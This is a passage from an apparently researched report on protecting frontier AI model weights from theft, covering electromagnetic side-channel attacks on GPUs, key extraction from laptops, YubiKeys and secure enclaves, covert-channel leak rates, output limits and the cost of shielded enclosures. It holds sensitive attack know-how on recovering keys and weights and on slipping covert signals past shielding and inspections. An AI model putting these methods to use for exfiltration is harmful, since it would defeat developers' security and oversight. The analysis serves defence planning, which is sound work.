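The range has also grown. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (February 2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented an attack that uses an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack. On five consumer GPUs, it identified layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and their settings, such as filter sizes, with 94 percent. Layer accuracy was about 87 percent at five meters but fell to 42 percent at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. The researchers left multi-GPU setups, which large language models often need, to future work.

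Text may leak as well as weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering a language model's output and its users' prompts from the electromagnetic signals of a small device running the model.

A developer that wants to hide its architecture has better public evidence for shielding than one that worries only about its weights.

All of these experiments used consumer cards or boards for small devices. No published test on a data-center accelerator from 2025 or 2026 is known, and *BarraCUDA* discusses such chips only in theory.

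### From 288 weights to a trillion

At 8 bits per weight, the example file holds a trillion weights, about 3.5 billion times as many as Kraken's layer. An attacker would need far fewer than the $10^{17}$ recordings it would take if each weight required its own 100,000, because a model uses many of its weights every time it runs and the attacker can search the same recordings for all of them. In one test, BarraCUDA used a single set of recordings for all 512 units of a layer.

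The analysis does need more computing as the number of weights grows. BarraCUDA took about five minutes of computing per 8-bit weight, so a trillion weights would take one GPU 9.5 million years. At the rental price that Qaiss and colleagues quote, a little over $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $180 billion, or 180 times the budget of an OC5 operation. Better software might bring the cost much closer to that budget, so the cost of analysis alone doesn't rule the attack out.

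Depth looks like a more serious obstacle. To recover weights in the tenth layer, the attacker has to calculate that layer's inputs, which depend on the weights recovered from the nine layers before it. Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Kraken, found that deeper layers took more recordings, although *BarraCUDA* argues that attacking more layers should not. In their noise-free simulation of an 11-layer network, the second layer took 500 recordings, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The attack failed on a 21-layer network with only slightly more weights than the 11-layer one, so the number of weights mattered little.

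They give two main reasons. An image classifier gradually discards information, so the inputs to its later layers vary less and give the attacker less to compare. Rounding also hides small differences. In the usual 16-bit format, the next number the chip can store after 8 is 8.0078125, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8, and the sum doesn't show which one the chip added.

If the number of recordings needed doubled with every layer, GPT-3's 96 layers would require about $10^{31}$ recordings. This is not a reliable estimate, because the simulations covered only image networks.

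Noise makes the problem worse even in the first two layers. Qaiss and colleagues set their simulated noise to match BarraCUDA's measurements. The attack correctly recovered 86 percent of the first layer's weights and 76 percent of those tested in the second when it had about 12 million recordings, the weights were random, and it was given the correct earlier values at every step. On a trained network and without those values, it recovered only 34 percent and 2 percent.

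The simulations may understate the risk from new methods because they used 16-bit floating-point numbers. Qaiss and colleagues say that whole-number weights, like those in Kraken's small network, might be easier to extract. Sums of whole numbers don't lose small differences to rounding, so a developer that runs its models with 8-bit whole numbers to save memory might remove that obstacle for an attacker, though the falling variety of inputs would still be an obstacle.

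A data center is also much more crowded than a laboratory bench. The Jetson Orin Nano's GPU has eight processing blocks, while a large data-center GPU has more than a hundred. *BarraCUDA* suggests that an attacker might need several probes to cover them all. A frontier model is usually spread across many such GPUs, each holding only part of the weights.

Servers also process prompts in batches, which can help or hurt the attacker. When BarraCUDA's network handled 16 inputs at once, the number of recordings needed per weight rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000, because the small GPU still processed the inputs a few at a time. A larger batch also uses each weight more often, which Kraken's method can exploit. But the attacker has to know the inputs, and in Kraken's tests for distant leaks, every batch consisted of one input repeated 32 or 128 times. On a commercial service, the other prompts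 in the batch come from strangers, and a customer can't tell which of thousands of machines will answer.

Neighboring machines add still more noise because they run at similar clock frequencies. If an antenna picks up all 72 GPUs in a rack equally well but only one is the target, the attacker needs roughly 72 times as many recordings as they would for that GPU alone. Other racks may run copies of the same model, which gives the attacker more places to listen, but each copy processes different prompts.

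Moving Kraken's antenna from one meter to ten would weaken the signal by about 20 dB, or a factor of 100. If the receiver's own noise stayed the same, the attack would need 200 million recordings instead of 2 million. At a tenth of a second each, they would take about eight months of continuous listening. An antenna with 20 dB more gain could cancel the loss, while a wall rated at 60 dB would multiply the eight months by a million. A state might be willing to listen for eight months if there were no wall, but so far the method has identified only one weight, with seven neighboring weights already known.

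### Stealing only part of a model

Horvath and colleagues reply to the problem of scale that many attackers won't need the whole model. Companies often take a model whose weights are public and adapt it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is one of the public model's weight matrices, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$ and is added to it. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536 weights, one for every 256 in $W$. A thief can download $W$, so he needs to steal only $B$ and $A$.

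A hospital or bank that has adapted a public model using private data could reasonably worry about this. But the addition for a single matrix is over 200 times the size of the layer that Kraken recovered, and a model may have such additions in every layer.

This attack doesn't fit a frontier model whose weights are all secret. The attacker can't download $W$, so they would have to recover all the weights, as Horvath and colleagues accept. A possible exception is a thief who already has an older version of the model, if the developer updated it only with a small addition. In that case, the first theft, probably by another route, did most of the damage.

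A thief might also settle for an approximate copy. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies these attacks at Binghamton University, argues in Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of a model that has billions of them. He thinks attackers should aim for a model that behaves the same way, using coarser clues such as how many weights are zero.

Qaiss and colleagues tried something similar with image networks. They kept the early layers their attack had recovered and retrained the rest, which took much less training data than training from scratch. For a frontier model, the thief would still have to train nearly all of its layers. Distillation through the public interface offers a similar saving and doesn't require an antenna.

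## Stealing a decryption key instead of the weights

A thief may be able to get a whole model by intercepting its decryption key instead of its weights. Careful developers encrypt the weights file in storage, and RAND recommends encryption of at least 256-bit strength from SL2 upward. The example file is about 31 billion times as long as a 256-bit key, so a leak of one bit per second would reveal the key in a little over four minutes but would take about 250,000 years to reveal the file.

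Much of the case for emanation protection depends on the difference between stealing the weights and stealing a key that decrypts them. RAND points out that even if a side channel can't leak the full weights, attackers can still use it effectively "by exfiltrating a key that enables decrypting model weights."

Imperfect recovery is also less of a problem for keys than for weights. An attacker who recovers all but 40 bits of a key can use a computer to try the remaining trillion or so combinations, and can recognize the right one because it decrypts the file into sensible numbers. When an attacker is recovering weights, an early mistake spoils the calculations for the weights that follow.

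### Keys that researchers have extracted

In *ECDH Key-Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Electromagnetic Attacks on PCs*, Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues (2016) recovered a key from a laptop in the next room. Their laboratory, LEISec, had earlier done the same from half a meter away. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a key from a YubiKey, a small device that people plug in to prove their identity when they log in.

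Two attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, targeted confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected area of the hardware. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reported TEE.fail in October.

| Source | Target | Method | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEISec | Laptop 50 cm away | Emanation | Consumer radio or USB receiver | Decryption key within seconds |
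| Genkin and colleagues | Laptop behind a 15 cm wall | Emanation | About $3,000 | Decryption key after 3.3 seconds of recording |
| Roche | YubiKey with its case open and a probe at the chip | Emanation | About €40,000, though Roche is confident that a €10,000 setup would do | Signing key after a few minutes of access and about 24 hours of computing |
| KU Leuven | Cloud server | Tap on the memory | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected memory |
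| The Hacker News | Server with current DDR5 memory | Tap on the memory | Under $1,000 | Several kinds of key |

The attack through the wall worked on GnuPG, a common program for encrypting email and files. To decrypt a message, GnuPG multiplies a point on a curve by the secret key, which is a very large number. It writes the key in digits that can be 1, 0 or −1, so 7 becomes 1, 0, 0, −1 (8 minus 1). It then works through the digits one by one, doubling its running result at each. It also adds the point if the digit is 1, or the point's inverse if the digit is −1.

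Doubling and adding give off different radio patterns, so the recording shows where the zeros are. To tell 1 from −1, Genkin and colleagues sent the laptop a message built around a point with an unusually short coordinate. Adding that point involves multiplying by a short number, and adding its inverse involves a long one. These operations are slow enough to show up at around 2 MHz, about a thousandth of the processor's clock speed, so fairly cheap equipment was enough.

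They recorded 66 decryptions and recovered all but the first five digits of the key, with two errors. By a rough count, that leaves at most 130 million candidates, which a computer can check against the matching public key.

This attack was easier than one on a data center would be. Genkin and colleagues chose a laptop model with a particularly clear signal and put the antenna directly across the wall from its voltage regulator. The attack also required the laptop to decrypt a message they had written. Some email programs decrypt incoming messages automatically, but a machine that holds the keys to a frontier model does not need to accept messages from strangers.

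The type of encryption also matters. GnuPG's method uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt. A developer would normally encrypt a large file with a cipher such as AES, which uses the same key for both, and Genkin and colleagues left attacking such ciphers on PCs as an open problem. However, GnuPG itself uses the two-key method to protect an AES key, and a developer who sends AES keys between machines in a similar way could expose them to this kind of attack.

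### A flaw in certified chips

The YubiKey attack took a key for signing, which is how the device proves its owner's identity. For each login, the chip picks a fresh random number $k$ and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod N$$

Here $d$ is the secret key, $h$ is a digest of the data that the chip signs, $r$ is a number that it derives from $k$, and $N$ is a fixed public number. An attacker can see everything except $k$ and $d$. Learning $k$ for just one signature is therefore enough to calculate the key:

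$$d = r^{-1}(ks - h) \bmod N$$

The chip was made by Infineon, and the time it took for the steps that produce $k^{-1}$ depended on the numbers involved. Roche detected these differences with a coil half a millimeter across. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, during which Infineon's chips went through about 80 security evaluations at the highest levels.

Roche took two years to find and exploit the signal, but others could then capture it much faster. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security firm NCC Group did so in two weeks with a home-made probe, although they ran out of time before recovering a key.

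This matters for weights because RAND's SL2 benchmark includes having staff log in with hardware keys such as YubiKeys. A thief would still have to take an employee's YubiKey, open it and return it unnoticed, and would often need the employee's password as well. The login might not give the thief access to the weights, since from SL3 authorized staff can't simply read the file. A shielded server room doesn't prevent this kind of theft because employees carry their YubiKeys home.

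According to NinjaLab, Roche's company, YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later don't use the vulnerable code. But the flaw also affected Infineon's TPMs, the chips that many computers use to check their software at startup. Roche advises people to keep using hardware keys, since even a vulnerable one protects against phishing.

### Cheap taps on memory

Battering RAM and TEE.fail used an interposer rather than emanations. The attacker fits this small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, so the server's memory traffic passes through it.

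The traffic is encrypted, but the same data written to the same place always produces the same encrypted text. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that attackers can use this to build a dictionary that translates encrypted text back into the original. The dictionary works for data with few possible values. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also compromise the kernel, the core of the server's operating system.

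TEE.fail recovered keys from protected areas on both Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys in some cases. A machine uses an attestation key to sign a statement that it is genuine and running approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which a key server releases a model's decryption key only to a machine that presents such a statement. A thief who can forge the statement might be able to get the key by requesting it from the server.

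A tap costs less than the equipment Genkin and colleagues used and gives a much cleaner signal, so emanations are probably not the easiest way to steal even a key, at least for a thief who can open the server. Genkin has also worked on tap attacks, as one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues presented in a 2026 poster.

A spy using an antenna doesn't have to enter the room, and an inspection of the server won't find the antenna. This method makes most sense for a spy who can rent the space next door but can't get any closer. RAND's SL4 rules against thin walls and shared rooms already address this situation. The laptop experiment is good evidence for those rules, because ordinary drywall with metal studs did not stop the attack.

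Genkin and colleagues expect most attackers not to bother with such techniques while software is so insecure. They consider their work most relevant to systems that are carefully protected against software attacks.

### The thief still needs the file

A decryption key is useless to a thief without the encrypted weights, and an emanation attack won't supply a terabyte of data. The thief has to get the encrypted file by another route, such as a network intrusion, an insider or a stolen disk.

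Encryption may even make this step easier, because a file that nobody can read seems safe to back up, ship or leave with an outside company. RAND describes how attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure part of the company's systems. It also notes that companies have often thrown away hard drives without properly destroying the data. The example file would fit on a single drive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that insecure backups can expose a model, however well the developer protects the machines that run it.

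A stolen key could also help decrypt weights recorded in transit. When a developer copies a model to a new data center, the whole file travels over cables, and an intelligence agency that has tapped them can record the encrypted file and look for the key later. The agency may need more than one key, since network connections usually add their own layer of encryption with temporary keys.

The second step is much harder if every copy of the file sits behind an output limit. Encryption doesn't make a file smaller, and encrypted data looks random, so the thief can't compress it. A thief with the key would have to wait about as long for the file as one without it. But the limit only slows copying over the connections it covers, so the developer also has to keep backups inside the protected system and stop people from walking out with drives.

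A key stolen through emanations is most valuable to a thief who can get the encrypted file but can't reach the decrypted weights, such as a contractor who handles backup disks or an agency with a cable tap. A hacker who controls the software that runs the model would gain less from the key, because that software already works with decrypted weights.

Even the contractor and the agency could get a key in other ways, such as bribing an administrator or tricking one into revealing a password. Jules Drean, co-founder of the confidential-computing company Tinfoil, writes that most breaches come from phishing, unpatched software or exposed credentials (Drean, 2025, *What About Side-Channels?*).

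### Guarding the keys first

A developer can respond to this threat without building a metal room around its GPUs by keeping its most important keys in a few hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key internally and never release it. A master key in the HSM encrypts the key to each file. A server that needs to load a model sends the encrypted file key to the HSM, which checks the request and returns the file key decrypted.

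This leaves far fewer places where a spy can listen for the master key, but it makes each of them more valuable. HSMs can also be breached. RAND lists drilling, acid, freezing, electromagnetic probes and irregular clock signals among the ways to attack secure hardware, and the Infineon case shows that a certified chip can still leak.

Better code can remove many leaks at the source. GnuPG's developers released a fix on the day Genkin and colleagues published their attack. The fixed version performs an addition at every digit, whether or not it is needed, so the sequence of operations no longer depends on the key. This makes decryption slower, but that is probably acceptable on a machine that only unlocks files. Infineon's flaw had a similar cause, since the time its chip took depended on secret numbers.

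Another method is to split the key into random parts that add up to it, and to choose new parts for every decryption:

$$k = k_1 + k_2 + \cdots + k_n$$

In this formula, $k$ is the secret key. The chip multiplies by each part separately and adds the results, so the answer is the same but the signals differ each time. An attacker can no longer average out the noise across dozens of recordings. Genkin and colleagues say this would defeat their attack, but not one that needs only a single recording.

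Changing keys frequently also helps against attacks that need many recordings, but it doesn't protect an encrypted file that has already been stolen. A thief who copied the file in January and gets January's key in March can decrypt that copy even if the key was changed in February. Drean says Tinfoil rotates the keys that protect its connections with users, so one stolen key exposes only a limited set of requests. The key to a weights file, however, exposes the entire model for as long as anyone holds a copy encrypted with it.

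Finally, the developer can shield the HSMs. They fit in a cabinet and produce far less heat than a rack of GPUs, so shielding them avoids most of the cooling trouble Bell Labs had with its mixer.

The laptop experiment gives a rough idea of how much such a cabinet could help. If it weakened the signal by 60 dB and the receiver noise stayed the same, an attacker would need about 66 million recordings instead of 66. The attacker would need about 180 years to collect them from an HSM that used its master key 1,000 times a day. A real cabinet might do worse, because shielding tends to be less effective against low-frequency magnetic fields. It also wouldn't stop a tap or a probe inside the cabinet, so the developer would still need locks, guards and inspections.

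### What remains exposed

The HSM protects the master key, but the file key has to leave the HSM. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, only the AI chip handles the decryption key for the weights. In another, the server's main processor decrypts the weights and then encrypts them again for the AI chip. Either way, keys that can unlock the model are in use in the data hall, on every machine that runs the model.

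The developer can limit the damage by encrypting each machine's share of the weights with a different key. If a model is spread over 100 machines, one stolen key decrypts only a hundredth of the weights. All 100 keys total only 25,600 bits, which is little data to steal, but the spy would have to attack all 100 machines, and many of them may be out of range of a single antenna.

The weights themselves are also exposed whenever the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the chips need fully decrypted weights because methods for computing on encrypted data are still too immature for AI on this scale. In designs with built-in protection, the decrypted weights stay in the AI chip's private memory. A thief trying to read them there by radio would face all the difficulties of the Kraken experiment.

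A physical attack on the running machines is the more immediate concern. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for confidential computing that withstands physical attacks, but RAND noted in 2024 that the versions available for GPUs did not. The makers of the main processors don't promise this protection either. Intel says interposer attacks are still outside the scope of its protections, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. For SL5, RAND recommends developing HSM-like devices that can run AI models, which would give the weights some of the protection that HSMs now give keys.

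## Leak rates and the cost of enclosures in a 2026 data center design

Almost any leak can carry a decryption key because the key is so short, but stealing the weights themselves requires a fast leak. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys how fast data could escape from a data center by hidden routes and estimates the cost of slowing it down. MIRI, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, designed the paper's defenses for treaty inspections, not to prevent theft.

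If rival countries agreed to limit how they use their AI chips, inspectors could attach monitors to a data center's cables, but the monitors would be useless if the owner could secretly send data around them. MIRI's design would limit such traffic to a few kilobits per second. The design is meant to stop the building's owner from sending data out, whereas an AI developer wants to keep thieves out of its own building, but physics limits a hidden channel in the same way in both cases.

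MIRI calls these routes side channels. Nearly all of them are really covert channels, because planted software or hardware does the sending.

### The speed limit of a noisy channel

The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data over a noisy channel:

$$C = B \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

$C$ is the capacity in bits per second. $B$ is the bandwidth, the width of the sender's frequency band in hertz (cycles per second). It limits how many separate pulses can pass each second. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal power divided by the noise power at the receiver. It limits how many pulse strengths the receiver can tell apart, and the logarithm converts that number into bits.

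If the signal and the noise are equally strong, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm of 2 is also 1, so a band 1 GHz wide can carry a gigabit per second. A defender who wants to allow only one kilobit per second in that band has to cut the rate by a factor of a million:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 2^{C/B} - 1 = 2^{0.000001} - 1 \approx 0.0000007$$

That means the signal must arrive about 62 dB below the noise. To limit the leak to 10 megabits per second over the same band, the signal needs to be only 22 dB below the noise. In this range, each tenfold cut in the leak rate requires the signal to be another 10 dB weaker.

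A spy can't get around the limit by spreading a weak signal over a wider band. When the ratio is far below 1, the formula simplifies to

$$C \approx 1.44\, B \cdot \frac{S}{N_0 B} = 1.44\, \frac{S}{N_0}$$

where $S$ is the signal's power and $N_0$ is the noise power in each hertz of the band. The bandwidth cancels out, because a wider band also lets in more noise.

The theorem gives a ceiling, and real equipment falls short of it.

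### How long a terabyte would take

A thief may not need the whole example file. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight. Many frontier models also consist of "experts," blocks of weights that the model uses only some of the time, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to give the thief dangerous capabilities. If each weight has 16 bits, these two reductions together make the file 16 times smaller. RAND recommends treating the file as at least ten times smaller, and preferably smaller still.

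Later work supports the larger discount. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, while a thief can repair the damage afterwards. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, which they count as a 16-fold reduction. After retraining, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was only 1.6 percent lower. The retraining took a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the model's original training data.

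Brown and colleagues think 100-fold compression may be possible, since larger models seem easier to compress. The evidence for this is weaker, because for a model with 70 billion weights they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well a restored model worked.

| Leak per second | Whole example file | Ten times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit | 254 years | 25 years | 2.5 years |
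| 5 kilobits | 51 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| 100 kilobits | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9 days |
| 300 kilobits | 10 months | 31 days | 3 days |
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 17 megabits | 5 days | 13 hours | 78 minutes |

At a leak rate of 5 kilobits per second, roughly what MIRI would tolerate, an attacker could not steal the whole file. A version compressed 10-fold would take five years to leak, and few models will still be worth stealing by then. A version compressed 100-fold would take only six months, so a developer that takes that much compression seriously would want to hold the leak closer to 1 kilobit per second, which needs about 7 dB more attenuation.

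A slow leak also gives the developer more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the developer has the same chance $p$ of detecting the theft each day, so a theft lasting $T$ days succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$. If $p$ is 1 percent, a thief leaking a megabit per second has a 39 percent chance of getting the whole file and a 91 percent chance of getting the version ten times smaller. At 100 kilobits per second, the chances fall to about one in 11,000 for the whole file and 39 percent for the smaller version. So even a mediocre shield could be useful if it slows the leak and someone is also looking for the transmitter.

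### Planted software and planted hardware

In the published demonstrations collected in MIRI's survey, covert channels that used only planted software sent between 5 bits and 300 kilobits per second. The fastest worked at point-blank range and still carried 100 kilobits per second through 15 centimeters of concrete. The only software channels in the survey that got through a metal enclosure ran at 5 and 40 bits per second. At 40 bits per second, sending even the version of the weights that is 100 times smaller would take more than 60 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take about six seconds.

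Purpose-built hardware is much faster. Demonstrated rates range from 100 bits to 17 megabits per second, and MIRI expects optimized devices to reach megabits per second by several routes. Many of these demonstrations were laboratory tests over a few centimeters in ideal conditions, so a device that also had to stay hidden in a server would probably be slower. Rates also fall with distance. One research group's equipment dropped from 800 kilobits per second at 0.7 meters to 180 kilobits per second at six meters.

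Every channel in this survey faster than 300 kilobits per second needs an implant, which someone has to install, perhaps a supplier before delivery or a bribed technician afterwards. A developer that inspects its equipment and supervises its technicians is therefore already defending against the fastest channels, and shielding is a second barrier in case those defenses fail.

Software channels require less preparation, because malware can arrive over the network or in a supplier's update. But the thief still needs a receiver nearby. For the fastest software channel, MIRI gives a range of about three meters for a computer with an ordinary metal case and more than eight meters for one with a glass panel. In a guarded data hall, getting that close would again take an insider or a hidden device.

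If time were short, MIRI would deal first with radio signals from standard components and with power lines, because it considers those the most serious channels that need no hidden hardware. That order seems sensible for a developer too, since malware could use these channels to send data out when the network is closed.

### Leaks beside the permitted traffic

A developer can close the network as a theft route, or nearly close it, by limiting output. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that. But a cap on the network cables doesn't limit what a hidden radio sends.

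RAND suggests output limits at three of its levels. At SL3, one option is to let researchers run any code on the weights as long as the total output stays below a limit such as 1 percent of the weights' size per year. A server might return no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 0.9 kilobits per second. At SL4, hardware limits the combined output of all network connections to a small share of the weights, such as 5 percent a year. For the example file, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any means, which averages about 154 kilobits per second.

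Oddly, the SL5 limit is 12 times as high as the SL4 limit for a file of this size. This is partly because the SL5 limit also covers disks and documents that people carry out, and because several people must approve each transfer. The tighter SL4 cap on network connections should still apply. For files larger than 12 terabytes, 50 gigabytes a month is the stricter limit.

A leak much slower than the permitted traffic adds little to the amount of data a thief could steal in bulk. A thief who could use the entire SL4 allowance would need 20 years to copy the example file, and an extra leak of one kilobit per second would shorten that to about 18.5 years. The same leak would add less than 1 percent to the SL5 average.

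A thief probably can't use the entire SL4 traffic allowance, because most of it carries legitimate output and the developer inspects it. Brown and colleagues assume that thieves have to hide stolen data inside ordinary responses, so they can use only a fraction of the traffic. If that fraction were 1 percent, the thief would get about 127 bits per second, and a leak of one kilobit per second would be about eight times as fast. Stealing the whole file would still take more than 200 years, but most of the stolen data would come from the leak. A developer should therefore compare a leak with the traffic that a thief could use unnoticed, which may be far below the allowance.

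Tighter caps would make leaks matter more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that caps could be stricter because text compresses much better than weights do. In one proposed arrangement, the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full response for the user. Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce outgoing data, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the protected area. Their draft standard requires a hardware cap but sets no number, so the developer must work it out from the model's size and the expected threat.

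RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. If the second group is right and developers do without them, the network will remain a far faster way to steal weights than any radio channel, and there will be little point in shielding against bulk theft.

### Sheet metal, filters and noise

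MIRI's example design encloses a unit of eight racks, which hold 576 GPUs in the Nvidia system it assumes. It combines several defenses for each route:

| Route | Main defenses |
|---|---|
| Radio | Metal enclosure, metal sheets between racks, jammers, antennas that listen for unexpected signals |
| Power cables | Filters and added noise |
| Cooling water and pipes | Grounding, and a tank where the water falls through air |
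| Optical fiber | Trusted devices that convert the light to an electrical signal and back |
| Sound and vibration | Metal enclosure, air gaps between racks, vibration-damping mounts |
| Tunnels under the floor | Glass plates that shatter when someone drills into them |
| Hidden devices | Visual checks, X-rays and teardowns |

The metal can be thin because an 800 MHz radio signal loses about 9 dB for every seven micrometers of mild steel. A one-millimeter sheet would in theory weaken the signal by more than 1,200 dB. The design covers at least five sides of the unit and treats metal under the whole floor as optional. To limit leaks through the openings, it runs air, water and cables through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. It also needs doors for maintenance.

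This is much weaker than the strictest government shielding. NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures, calls for attenuation of up to 100 dB at 10 GHz. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, reaching that level requires shielding on all six sides, special doors and filters, and careful treatment of every opening. An ordinary SCIF, with foil between layers of drywall, doesn't reach it. MIRI notes that some existing enclosures do, but that building one around AI racks would be complicated because of their strong airflow, heavy power cables and many optical fibers. MIRI's design relies on jamming to make up for the weaker shielding.

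Power cables show why the design needs several layers. Commercial filters typically let through signals in the kilohertz range as well as the mains current. If a filter passes a 10 kHz band and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10 kilobits per second. If the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, each can carry about 67 kilobits per second. The unit has 64 power cables, so the total could be from 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second, at least a hundred times more than MIRI would tolerate. Added noise would reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable, or between one and a few kilobits per second for the whole unit.

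The jamming noise would normally interfere with the defender's own sensors too, but the defender knows exactly what noise it is generating and can subtract it from their readings. Researchers have done this with ordinary radios and suppressed the noise by 39 dB. The jammer can also pause briefly, at moments the spy can't predict, so the sensors can take readings without the noise.

MIRI's jamming calculation looks too optimistic when the listener is outside the enclosure. It divides the weakened signal by the jammer's full power, which is reasonable for a receiver hidden in the next rack. But the jammers are inside the enclosure, so the wall weakens their noise as well. Suppose that, without the wall, a hidden transmitter's signal would reach an outside listener as strong as the ordinary noise there. With a 30 dB wall and a jammer 32 dB above the ordinary noise, the jamming would arrive only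 2 dB above that noise. The signal would then be 34 dB below the total noise, rather than the necessary 62 dB, which allows more than 500 kilobits per second instead of one. Against an outside listener, the wall has to provide most of the protection, unless the sensors force the thief to use a very weak transmitter.

### What the parts cost

MIRI estimates that the parts for one unit would cost $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million per rack, that is 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the eight racks. The enclosure uses about half a ton of raw steel, which costs less than $450. Power filters are probably the largest item and the hardest to price, because manufacturers now build them mostly by hand and to order. The lower estimate assumes mass production for data centers worldwide, and a single developer buying filters next year would not benefit from that.

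A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 174 units, with parts costing between $6 million and $26 million, compared with about $5.6 billion for the racks. The parts estimate excludes guards and inspections, which MIRI expects to cost more than the enclosure. If inspectors destroyed ten racks in a search for hidden devices, the $40 million loss would exceed the cost of parts for the whole cluster. For clusters that train models, optical converters could also add a few percent to the cost of the servers, which would push the total added cost above 1 percent.

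Independent prices for shielded rooms are hard to find. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) offers a rough budgeting model, which expired in 2014. The model adds SCIF surcharges to the price of an ordinary office building, $252.40 per square foot in its sample. One surcharge is 100 percent of the office price for a SCIF that needs TEMPEST shielding and 30 percent for one that needs only soundproofing. The difference, 70 percent of the office price, is about $177 per square foot.

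MIRI's enclosure uses 68 square meters of panels. If it is square and 2.5 meters high, it covers about 230 square feet of floor, which would cost about $41,000 to shield at the Army's rate. The model's other surcharges for a small SCIF, including security staff to watch the builders at the highest threat rating, bring the total to about $186,000 in 2012 dollars, or 0.6 percent of the price of eight racks.

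The two estimates are surprisingly close, but the Army's figures are for offices, which need far less power and cooling than AI racks. They also show that a list of parts can leave out large costs such as security labor. In the sample, for an unshielded SCIF of 7,500 square feet, security labor costs $1.7 million, more than the $1.5 million for the extra construction.

Even so, the price of the metal and filters probably shouldn't determine whether a developer builds the enclosures. If MIRI's upper estimate were ten times too low, the parts would still cost less than 5 percent of what the hardware costs. Lost floor space, awkward maintenance and delays to a new cluster could easily cost the developer more than the parts, and neither estimate includes them.

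### From treaty inspections to theft

MIRI's conclusions come from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the design. MIRI calls the cost estimate a work in progress. It expects that countries would want to build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design, and a developer should want the same.

The treaty setting also makes the defender's job easier. Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working paper from the same institute, that a country will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Catching the country once may be enough, so the defender can keep adding sensors and inspections until cheating is no longer worth the risk. A thief loses much less by being caught. A spy agency still has the weights if its transmitter is found after the transfer, and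 if the transmitter is found earlier, the agency can deny everything and try another route.

Random inspections are also less effective against thieves. If a share $p$ of the racks contain hidden hardware and inspectors take apart $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one device is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

provided that they never miss a device in a rack they open. A country that wants to run a large secret program may have to modify many racks. If it modifies a fifth of them, inspecting ten gives an 89 percent chance of catching it. A thief may need only one transmitter. If that is in one rack out of a thousand, the same ten inspections have a 1 percent chance of finding it. A developer would do better to check every delivery and watch everyone who opens a rack.

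In other respects the developer's job is easier. MIRI has to assume that a government owns the building, employs the technicians and may have designed the cooling system to carry hidden signals. A developer chooses its own suppliers and staff, so it can probably do without the glass plates.

The biggest gap in the design is that it tolerates leaks of a few kilobits per second. MIRI accepts this rate because it is useless for a common method of training across separate machines and barely useful for running a model secretly. The rate is also too slow to steal a terabyte but fast enough to steal a key, so a developer that adopted the design would still have to protect its keys separately.

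If bulk theft is the main worry, the design weakens Gladstone AI's argument that developers must decide on shielding before they build. MIRI's enclosure would not meet TEMPEST standards, but it is meant for existing data centers. If a prototype worked, a developer could leave room around its racks and in its power and cooling systems, and delay buying the metal until its other defenses were good enough for the enclosure to matter.

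## Recorded thefts and the cost of insider, supplier and network defenses

Judging by how people have taken AI secrets so far, shielding won't matter much until developers improve their other defenses. Most known losses involve people who already had access and used ordinary tools such as cloud storage and file-sharing sites. None of the cases below involved emanations.

### Weights that leaked from outside copies

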